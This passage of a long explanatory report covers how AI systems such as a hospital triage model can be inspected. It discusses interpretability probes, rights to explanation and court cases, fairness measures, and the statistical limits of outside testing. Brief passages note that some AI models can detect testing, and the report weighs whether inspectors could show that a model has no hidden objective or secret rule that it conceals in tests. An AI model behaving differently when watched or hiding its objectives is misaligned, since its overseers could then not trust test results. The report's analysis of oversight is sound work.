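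Seth and Sankarapu consider this the most serious objection to their position. They propose that an inspector combine probes with two other kinds of evidence. The first is activation patching, in which she replaces the activations in one part of the network with those from a different input and sees whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, that part has a causal role. She would also compare the model before and after its safety training, to check that the pattern appeared when the developer says it did. Agreement among all three would be more convincing than a probe alone.

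They think inspectors could already run probes and smaller patching tests, inside secure hardware, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Patching and before-and-after comparisons are not yet feasible on the largest models. Their example claim, that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, is also about the model's behavior. Even a successful trial would not settle whether anyone could use these methods to show that a model has no hidden objective.

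### From finding a problem to fixing it

Konrad and colleagues argue that understanding a system should not be a condition of using it, and that understanding would not be enough anyway. A hospital could understand a simple triage score perfectly and still fail to notice that the score had stopped working. They also cite Basu and colleagues' clinical finding of a 53-percentage-point gap between what a language model represented internally and what it output to the user.

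Basu and colleagues gave the model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 400 short descriptions of patients, of which 144 involved a danger that needed action. The model's answers identified 65 of the 144, or 45.1 per cent. A probe of its activations scored 98.2 per cent at separating dangerous cases from harmless ones. The gap is the difference between these two figures.

The 53-point gap doesn't measure anything definite, because the two figures measure different things. The 98.2 per cent is a measure of how well the probe ranks dangerous cases above harmless ones, while the 45.1 per cent is the share of dangerous cases the model caught. The lower figure also came from software that searched the answers for urgent phrases and missed some warnings. With better software it rose to 72.9 per cent, which would reduce the gap to 25 points.

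The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. A doctor invented 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A probe that only distinguished invented cases from real ones would have scored about 83 per cent.

The attempts to correct the models' mistakes are better evidence of the limits of current tools. Basu and colleagues tried four approaches across Qwen and Steerling-8B. The most successful pushed Qwen's activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 19 of the 79 cases Qwen had missed, but caused it to miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. With another, they found 3,695 internal features associated with danger, but turning up the top 20 corrected no mistakes.

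This is a problem for anyone who hopes to repair a model's errors by adjusting its internals while it runs. It matters less for an inspector, who only needs to detect a problem and can then tell the hospital to stop using the model. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. The hospital would have to check the alarm against what happened to real patients, just as it checks the model.

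## The view that affected people are owed reasons

Even if engineers came to understand the triage model completely, the patient who waited five hours might still know only that it misses fewer than 1 critical patient in 100. That claim may be true, but it is about patients as a group, and she wants to know about her own case.

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, of whom 950 would not have repaid. That is a good record, but the other 50 were denied loans they would have repaid. They can't tell from the record that they are among the 50, or whether the error came from the lender's rule or a clerk's typing. On this view, the lender owes all 1,000 applicants an explanation they can dispute.

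### What a right to explanation would protect

Philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) begins with Josef K., whom the authorities in Kafka's novel *The Trial* arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. He cannot obey rules he doesn't know or contest a verdict without knowing its basis. Vredenburgh calls the ability he lacks informed self-advocacy. People use it when they comment on a proposed rule, plan their lives to meet a rule, or challenge a mistake in applying it.

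Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A right limits what decision-makers may do. People should have one only if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, nothing else protects that interest as well, and the cost is tolerable for everyone.
2. People have such an interest in informed self-advocacy when an institution has power over them and they cannot realistically avoid it, as with courts, welfare offices and lenders.
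3. Opaque rules threaten that interest, whether a computer or an official applies them.
4. Explanations protect it better than mere evidence that something went wrong.
5. Institutions can afford to explain their decisions if they owe people the general rule and the reasons for it, but not every detail.
6. So people have a right to explanation against these institutions.

The fourth step matters most for the other views, since audits and tests can supply evidence without explanations. Vredenburgh tests it on the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer rejected him after a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known how to interpret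 it. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer was using the score to measure trustworthiness, or that it is a poor measure.

A harder problem is that an explanation simple enough for most people to follow may be wrong about a complex system, while an accurate one may be useless to anyone who can't afford an expert. Vredenburgh would give people free help from experts, much as caseworkers help people deal with welfare offices. She also thinks that explaining the general rule a system follows is often enough. Australia's automated system for detecting overpaid benefits spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. A fruit picker who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no work. Once campaigners publicised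 the method, people could see why their debt notices were wrong without needing individual explanations.

The Australian method can be stated in one sentence, but a large neural network may have no rule that simple. A simplified account of it could make people think they understand it when they don't. Vredenburgh accepts that this will sometimes happen. She would forbid systems whose rules people have no chance to learn when the stakes are high and an institution is distributing harms or things people are entitled to. She would allow looser explanations for competitive benefits such as jobs, and would not apply the right to low-stakes decisions.

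*No right to an explanation*, a paper in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. One objection to Vredenburgh's fourth step is that people could be offered a fresh decision instead of reasons. If an independent official reconsidered every refused loan, the official might find the lender's mistakes without anyone explaining them. Vredenburgh replies that an appeal is no use to people who don't know whether they should appeal. Automatic review would solve that problem, but an applicant who was refused again would still not know what to do differently next time.

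### What three courts required

In three prominent cases, courts have had to decide how much of this argument the law accepts. None ordered the company to publish its formula, but they differed in what they required instead.

The first is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge had a report from COMPAS, the risk tool described earlier, which rated Loomis high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed terms that included six years in prison.

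Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated how the program weighed factors and calculated scores as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this prevented him from checking whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It pointed out that he had seen the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, so he could have corrected a false entry, such as his number of arrests. But even if all 21 answers were correct, he couldn't check whether the program had combined them properly.

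The court did limit the use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. Any report that includes them must warn the judge of four things:

- The developer keeps the weighing of factors secret.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
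- Some studies have raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Someone has to keep checking and adjusting such tools as populations change.

These warnings give a judge reasons to distrust the score but no way to work out how much. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, which helped the state's case but also leaves the score's contribution unclear. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the tool's developer has said he did not design it for sentencing.

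A federal court in Texas took secrecy more seriously in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district scored teachers on their pupils' test progress and used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. The software company SAS kept the code and the details of the calculation secret, so a teacher could not work out her own score. The district admitted that data-entry mistakes or faulty code could make a score wrong. It also told teachers that correcting one score would require rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change everyone else's results.

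The judge rejected the argument that the scoring method was too irrational to be lawful. But he allowed the teachers to go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure, because they had no meaningful way to check the calculation. He did not require SAS to reveal its secrets. He reasoned that if the district could not reconcile the secrecy with a fair procedure, it would have to stop dismissing teachers based on the scores. The district settled before trial, so there was no final ruling, but it agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while nobody could verify them. The case offers a useful alternative to forced disclosure, in which the company keeps its secrets but the public body may not rely on its scores.

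The European case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. She asked how the agency had reached that result. It claimed trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her indicated very good credit. The Austrian court saw clear signs that the agency's account was false, since a person with very good credit should have been able to get the contract.

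The Austrian court's expert thought she needed the formula, the value it assigned to each of her characteristics, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the answer. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that she had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the Austrian court confirmed that the result the agency gave her differed from the one that led to the refusal, the agency also had to explain why.

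The agency could still keep its formula from her. But if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at risk, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

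This combines an explanation for the affected person with private inspection by someone who can see more. The Court described the regulator's task as balancing rights, not checking the explanation, but a regulator who has seen the real formula is well placed to notice a false explanation. The right covers only significant decisions that a machine makes alone. The hospital could argue that its nurses decide and the triage model only advises them. That argument would be weaker if the nurses nearly always followed the model, because in an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (2023), the same Court treated a credit score as the decision where the lender relied heavily on it.

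### Reasons that leave the box closed

People can get some grounds for objecting to a decision without learning how the system works. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must tell her the "principal reasons", usually in a letter called an adverse-action notice. The woman in the earlier loan example, who earned £40,000 and owed £12,000 a year in debt payments, fell 4,000 short of the secret threshold of 20,000. Her lender might write that her debt payments were too high for her income. If she paid off a debt last month, she would then know what to dispute, but not how much lower her payments would have to be to qualify.

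A counterfactual explanation fills that gap. It specifies a change in the applicant's data that would have reversed the decision. The lender can look for one by rerunning the system on altered figures:

*find the x′ that minimises distance(x, x′), provided that rule(x′) = approve*

- *x* is the applicant's actual data.
- *x′* is the altered data.
- *distance* is a measure of how large the change is, which the designer chooses.

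An income of £44,000 would have been enough, and so would debt payments of £10,000, because the rule counts debt payments twice. If the designer measures distance in pounds, the lender will tell her about the debts, because £2,000 is a smaller change than £4,000. If he measures it by how hard each change is for an ordinary borrower, the lender might tell her about her income instead. Either answer would be true and would help her more than a page of code.

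But a true counterfactual can also conceal the reason that matters. Suppose the lender secretly requires a score of 25,000 from people in one postcode, and an applicant there scores 22,000. The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with £3,000 more income, without mentioning that she would also have got it if she had lived across the road in a different postcode. She would take the second explanation to a regulator.

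Following the advice may also not help her. She may sell her car to pay off a debt, lose the job she drove to, and end up with a lower score. Or she may do exactly what the lender suggested and find that it has since raised the threshold. If the lender had published a commitment to its rule, she could at least prove that the rule had changed. Vredenburgh prefers to tell people what generally causes borrowers to repay, so that they improve their finances and not just the figures the lender looks at.

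Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, objects that counterfactuals, even when they work, give the decision-maker more power over people. She imagines a child protection agency whose algorithm rates a family as high risk. The agency tells the parents that they could keep their child if they moved house or got mental health treatment. The parents can hardly refuse, they may not see why the change would help, and they cannot examine the reasoning. They could at least argue with a human caseworker who made the same demands.

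Counterfactual explanations also take the rule for granted. In 2025 the US State Department began using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups, and to revoke visas on that basis. A counterfactual explanation would tell a student which posts to avoid in future. But she might object to the government punishing that kind of post at all, and to make that objection she would need to know what the policy was and who was responsible for it.

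### When the provider writes the explanation

In all these examples, the organisation that made the decision also chooses what to say about it. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) argue in *Reclaiming transparency* that this has changed what people mean by transparency. Under what they call the logic of disclosure, outsiders see the original records, such as minutes or data, and draw their own conclusions. Under the logic of communication, the organisation withholds the records and describes them instead. If officials accept the description as transparency, the organisation no longer seems to need a reason for keeping the rest secret.

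They were criticising the draft of the EU's AI Act, which they found provided more for secrecy than for public access. They worry that nobody outside checks the provider's account. In the case of the Austrian credit agency, for example, the woman discovered the apparent falsehood only because her score so obviously conflicted with the refusal. If the agency had shown her a mediocre score, she would probably have believed it. Explanations can also be bad without being dishonest. Brännström and colleagues point out that some questions have no answer in a system's structure, and that a program which produces an explanation anyway will give an approximation at best.

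Busuioc and colleagues concede that raw records are harder to read, and they don't expect ordinary citizens to read them. Journalists, academics and campaign groups can read the records for the public and alert people to problems. This is a reason to want disclosure as well as explanations, though it applies more strongly to government records than to a model's weights, which few journalists could interpret.

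Governments can also control what they disclose by designing the form. In November 2025 Canada published its first federal register of AI systems, covering 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry for *Bureaucratic Silences*. The register's fields include each system's purpose, users, developer and data sources. About a quarter of the entries do not specify the data. Few explain what training staff receive, and many don't cover how often the system might be wrong or what an official can do when she disagrees with it.

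One entry in the register covers a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal data. A traveller whom officers keep stopping could learn from the register that the tool exists, but not whether an officer reviews each match or how to correct a mistaken one. Das and colleagues call this "visibility without contestability".

The study examined only the register, not the systems, so a missing description of training doesn't show that staff went untrained. Canada also requires separate impact assessments for automated decisions. 86 per cent of the systems are for internal use, so there may be no refused applicant to answer. Still, departments wrote most about the technology and its efficiency, and least about the human decisions that a person might want to challenge.

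### Reasons invented afterwards

Sceptics reply that reasons are worth less than they seem, because people make them up. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and almost all denied that position had affected them. A loan officer's reasons, or a language model's, may be no more reliable. If so, a right to explanation might give people only a plausible account of how a decision was made.

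Vredenburgh has a partial answer. She asks for the rule and the reasons that justify it, not the decision-maker's motives, and people can judge a justification without knowing what an official was thinking. American discrimination law already works somewhat like this. Motives are hard to prove, so investigators look for statistical patterns, and an employer whose hiring shows a troubling pattern has to justify its methods.

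Others can also test a stated reason if it is specific enough. If the lender writes that it refused the woman because £12,000 of debt payments was too much for an income of £40,000, it should have refused everyone else with those figures. An inspector can search the records for approved applicants with the same figures. If she finds many, the reason was false or incomplete, whether or not the lender believed it. If an employer rejects someone for "poor fit", an inspector has nothing to test in this way. So the right to explanation protects people better when the explanation is specific enough to test and somebody has access to the other cases.

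### Two true claims about fairness

The best-known dispute over which measure of fairness matters also involves COMPAS. In 2016 ProPublica compared COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the next two years. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would be arrested again.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those not arrested again, share scored medium or high | 44.9% | 23.5% |
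| Of those arrested again, share scored low | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those scored medium or high, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe defended COMPAS with figures like those in the third row, which suggest that a high score means roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Both claims are specific and true, and outsiders can check them against the same records.

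Better engineering would not have removed the conflict. The next table uses invented figures for two groups of 100 people. By two reasonable measures, the tool works equally well for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and arrested again | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, but not arrested again | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flags that were right | 30 of 50 = 60% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
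| Share of rearrested people whom the tool flagged | 30 of 50 = 60% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| Share of the others whom it wrongly flagged | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

A person in group A who would not be arrested again is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the reason in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). In any group,

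*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

- *f* is the share of people not arrested again whom the tool wrongly flags.
- *p* is the share of the group arrested again.
- *v* is the share of flags that are right.
- *c* is the share of rearrested people whom the tool flags.

If *v* and *c* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, *f* must differ too, except in trivial cases such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. Designers could equalise *f* by making the tool flag more people in group B. To raise *f* there to 40 per cent, the tool would have to flag 32 people who would not be arrested again. If it still flagged the same 12 who would be, only 12 of its 44 flags, or 27 per cent, would be correct. A judge would then need to know which group a defendant belonged to before she could interpret a flag.

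Both claims are also based on arrests, not crimes. If police arrest people in group A more readily for the same conduct, *p* is too high for that group, and a flag may count as "right" partly because of where the police were looking.

A company that can choose its own claims will choose one it passes. Even if Northpointe had proved its claim cryptographically or had an auditor certify it, a defendant whom COMPAS wrongly flagged would have been no better off. The defendant cares about the first row of ProPublica's figures, while a judge deciding how to read a score cares about the third. Engineers and auditors have no special authority to decide whose concern should come first.

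Pamuk argues that this choice belongs to the public. She wants governments to justify the system as a whole, in terms people can understand, by standards set through a political process. Officials would have to state how the system distributes benefits and burdens, and who is responsible for that distribution. For COMPAS, a legislature would have to openly defend a tool that wrongly flags Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones, or accept scores that mean different things for different groups. Loomis would still need an answer about his own score, because it could be wrong even under a fair policy.

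## What testing from outside can show

Supporters of all five views would test the triage model, but they disagree about how much passing a test shows. The number of cases limits what an inspector can conclude from outside testing, however careful she is.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an inspector tries the model on *n* critical patients, drawn at random from the kind the hospital treats, and it ranks none of them too low. If the model fails each patient independently with probability *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, she rules out any failure rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate she can't rule out is therefore the solution of

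(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an inspector runs n tests and sees no failures, the rule of three gives 3/n as an upper bound on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. An inspector who always uses the rule will set the bound too low at most about one time in 20. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who were claiming no deaths from keyhole operations. A surgeon with 60 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above 5 per cent, but not one of 4 per cent.

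The inspector needs about 30,000 trials without an error to show that the triage model ranks fewer than 1 critical patient in 10,000 too low. Only critical patients count, because the model can't make this mistake with anyone else. A hospital that sees 1,000 of them a year would need 30 years. The model could rank 30,000 past critical patients from stored records in an afternoon, but the hospitals would have to know what happened to each patient, and the company must not have trained the model on those records. Running 300 patients a hundred times each would not help, because the repeats aren't independent.

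The hospital's agreement allows 1 miss in 100, which 300 clean trials would support. But a model that misses only 1 in 200 has just a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 patients without a miss, so an inspector who insists on a clean record will reject many models that are good enough. She can allow some misses if she tests more patients:

| Misses | Patients needed to show a rate below 1 in 100 |
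|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 4 | 915 |

Suppose the hospital's six-month log records 500 critical patients and 4 misses. The recorded rate is 0.8 per cent, so the company has kept its promise. But the underlying rate could be as high as 1.8 per cent, so next year's patients can't assume their risk is below 1 per cent. The agreement should specify which of the two rates the promise covers.

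### Failures too rare to test for

The usual target for passenger aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the target is so low. Even if one critical system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one catastrophic failure from that system in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

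The 3/*n* bound applies to hours of operation as well as to patients. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a machine fails no more than once per billion hours on average, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure. One machine running day and night would take roughly 342,000 years, and a thousand machines would take about 342 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this target would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

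Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer should believe if she starts with no opinion about the program:

*chance of surviving another t hours* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Here *t*₀ is the number of hours the program has run without failure. After 1,000 such hours, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving another million. Anyone confident about the next million hours after such a short test must have been nearly as confident before it, and needs other evidence to justify that confidence.

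Engineers have tried to shorten the wait by correcting each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on fewer than 0.1 per cent after they removed six. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, and those that remain may cause failures only very rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

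Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than they would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for every team.

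Very reliable software can exist. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew the switches were this reliable only because many copies had been in use for a long time, and a regulator has to decide before such a record exists.

Littlewood and Strigini accept other kinds of evidence, including a simple design, mathematical proof, and the developer's record, but find that each adds only a little. If a developer has met the target on all ten of its previous products, and we had no prior opinion of the developer, we should put the chance that it will succeed again at 11/12, or about 92 per cent. That leaves far too much doubt for a one-in-a-billion claim. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Combining all this evidence with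 a long test without failures would raise confidence, but not nearly enough.

Their most practical suggestion is to design the surrounding system so that no program has to be that reliable. British guidelines for nuclear power told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 times it was needed, so a plant that needed more safety had to add separate mechanisms. Assessors could support that rate with 30,000 failure-free trials. The hospital could apply the same principle by having a nurse recheck everyone the model places in the two lowest levels.

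Faster computers don't remove the limit, because a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs every second and testers would have to simulate billions of hours of them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing for critical software but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate these low failure rates. Systems that receive inputs less often are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if each input could be tested in a tenth of a second. But testers also have to know the right answer for every case, and working it out often takes longer than running the program.

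### Self-driving cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American road crashes were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to do that.

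By the end of June 2026, one company had almost covered that distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
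|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag released in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The top row is based on only about 3 crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58, but luck is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Even the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on Waymo's expected number of crashes is just under 8, still about 86 per cent below the benchmark.

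Waymo could get a clear result by counting injuries because they are much more common than deaths. It still hasn't driven far enough to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. To draw a conclusion about deaths, readers have to assume that they fall along with serious injuries. That is plausible, but an unusual software fault could cause a fatal crash while causing few minor ones.

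The results also depend on how Waymo estimates the human rate. It uses police reports and the distance people drive in the same cities, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the 82 per cent difference in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or for crashes that set off airbags, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures.

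The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers, using about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even minor contact to the federal government, so the researchers counted only crashes they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. These made up 22 per cent of the 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent, close to the company's own figure.

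The results varied more by city. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's analysis of injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest improvement of any city, at 90 per cent. Both can be right because they cover different years and types of crash, but an official in San Francisco would need to know which analysis a figure came from.

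Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) includes several other objections. Some critics say it is unfair to compare new cars full of expensive sensors with all human-driven cars, including old ones and those with distracted drivers. The difference in accidents might then come mainly from automatic emergency braking. This is a good objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in an equally modern car. It matters less to pedestrians, who have to cross in front of whatever cars are on the road.

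Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that published totals can be used as public relations to play down unusual situations, traffic jams and minor incidents. Clubic notes that the driverless cars often travel empty between rides, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. According to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped, so the results can't support a claim about country roads.

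Even so, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on these streets is strong, and researchers got it without examining the software. But they needed more than black-box access, relying also on crash reports that companies must file under a federal order and on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't have to publish comparable mileage, so outsiders can't easily calculate their crash rates. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the current data would not be good enough to keep monitoring the cars as their numbers grow.

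### When the use differs from the test

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the tested cases resemble those the system will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program has no single reliability, because its failure rate depends on what people ask it to do. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one setting from tests in a different one.

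Suppose the triage model misses 0.1 per cent of critical patients with typical symptoms and 5 per cent of those with unusual ones. In a city hospital where 5 per cent of critical patients have unusual symptoms, it will miss about 0.35 per cent overall. In a hospital for the elderly where 40 per cent have unusual symptoms, the same software will miss about 2.1 per cent, six times as many. An inspector could predict this if she knew both error rates and the mix of patients, but not from the first hospital's average alone.

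Testers can reduce the problem by sampling from real use, as the hospital does when it logs every arrival. But conditions can still change after the test, for example in an epidemic. Some AI models can also detect testing, so even a perfectly chosen set of cases may not show how they behave in use.

### When an average hides a failing part

One AI model in *The Checking Problem* scored 0.927 overall, less than 3 percentage points behind the next model, but it scored 0.319 on reconciling accounts, about 60 points behind that same model. The four models would have looked similar to a buyer who compared only their overall scores.

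Even within reconciliation, a yes-or-no question could hide the model's weakness. Half the test statements contained a planted discrepancy, so guessing would get about half the answers right, and the model did no better. It found the correct amount of the discrepancy far less often. Someone who asked only whether the figures in a single statement agreed might easily have concluded that the model worked.

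The study also compared a single demonstration with repeated trials. Of 72 combinations of model, task and set-up, 57 got everything right in at least one run on one case, but only 32 met a stricter standard, which required at least 99 per cent accuracy across all cases and, where they applied, consistent answers, genuine quotations and useful confidence ratings. This was a small study by one researcher, who chose the standard himself and generated many of the test documents with a computer program, so the exact proportions may not apply elsewhere.

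The answer key can also be wrong. One case in the study had an incorrect official answer, so two models lost marks for answering correctly, and a third looked perfect because it gave the same wrong answer. The researcher found the error only because the result looked implausible.

To find a group of patients for whom the system fails, the inspector has to test enough cases from each group separately. If one critical patient in ten speaks little of the local language, 300 trials without a failure will include only about 30 of those patients. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10 per cent for them, compared with 1 per cent for all patients. She would need 300 patients from that group to make the same claim about them, and she can test only the groups she has thought of.

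### When the system changes after the test

A test result applies to the version that the inspector tested. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined whether customers of nine AI companies could tell if they were getting that version. They looked at what each company published and what its service revealed:

| What the company provides | Companies, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered versions | 9 |
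| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| The exact version it tested, under a name customers can request | 1, in part |
| A way to confirm that the model in service is the one it tested | 0 |
| Terms of service that permit outside performance tests | 3 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking". Customers can request dated versions of GPT-5, but the report doesn't specify which one produced the results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten releases. DeepSeek listed the releases publicly, but a hospital that tested "deepseek-chat" at the start and never checked the list would have ended up using a very different model.

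Abraham and Bucknall worked from outside, so they can't tell whether any company secretly replaced a model it had tested. Customers can look for changes by sending the same questions every week. If an update affects 1 answer in 1,000, they need about 3,000 questions for a 95 per cent chance of catching an affected one. They need more if the model's answers vary even without an update, as a chatbot's often do. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that could discourage even this kind of testing.

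Companies could make checking easier. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester can record the hash and compare it later. But she still has to trust Replicate to run the file the hash identifies. If she doesn't trust it, she needs secure hardware or a cryptographic proof.

Strictly, the count of clean trials starts again from zero after every change, because a correction can introduce a new fault. Waymo has presumably updated its software many times over 271.3 million miles, so no single version drove them all. The triage company could easily rerun each new version on stored records, but it might gradually adjust the model to those patients. The inspectorate should therefore keep some records that the company never sees.

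### What outside testing can settle

The table sorts claims by what a careful tester could establish with black-box access and records of what happened in each case.

| Result | Type of claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Can settle | The system has an ability | The model can use a nurse's note written in Spanish |
| Can settle | A result on past cases | The model ranked no more than 1 in 100 of last winter's critical patients too low |
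| Can settle, but only by disproving it | The system never does something | Changing only a patient's insurer never changes her ranking |
| Can only bound | A moderate failure rate | The model misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 critical patients like those tested |
| Can only bound | A comparison with people | Driverless taxis have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets |
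| Can only bound, using the group's own cases | A failure rate in a small group | The model misses fewer than 1 in 100 critical patients who speak little of the local language |
| Cannot reach | A very rare failure | The flight software fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours |
| Cannot reach | Performance in untested conditions | A model tested only on adults is safe for children |
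| Cannot reach, though it may expose a change | The version in use | The model on the ward is the one that the inspectorate tested |
| Cannot reach | The absence of something hidden | The model has no secret rule that it would conceal in tests |

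## Finance and whether inspectors can be relied on

Someone testing the triage model from outside can't tell whether the company left awkward cases out of its records or runs a second version that it never declared. An inspector has to check inside the company, and everyone else has to trust her. Investors have relied on paid inspectors for more than a century, so finance has a long record of how reliable they are.

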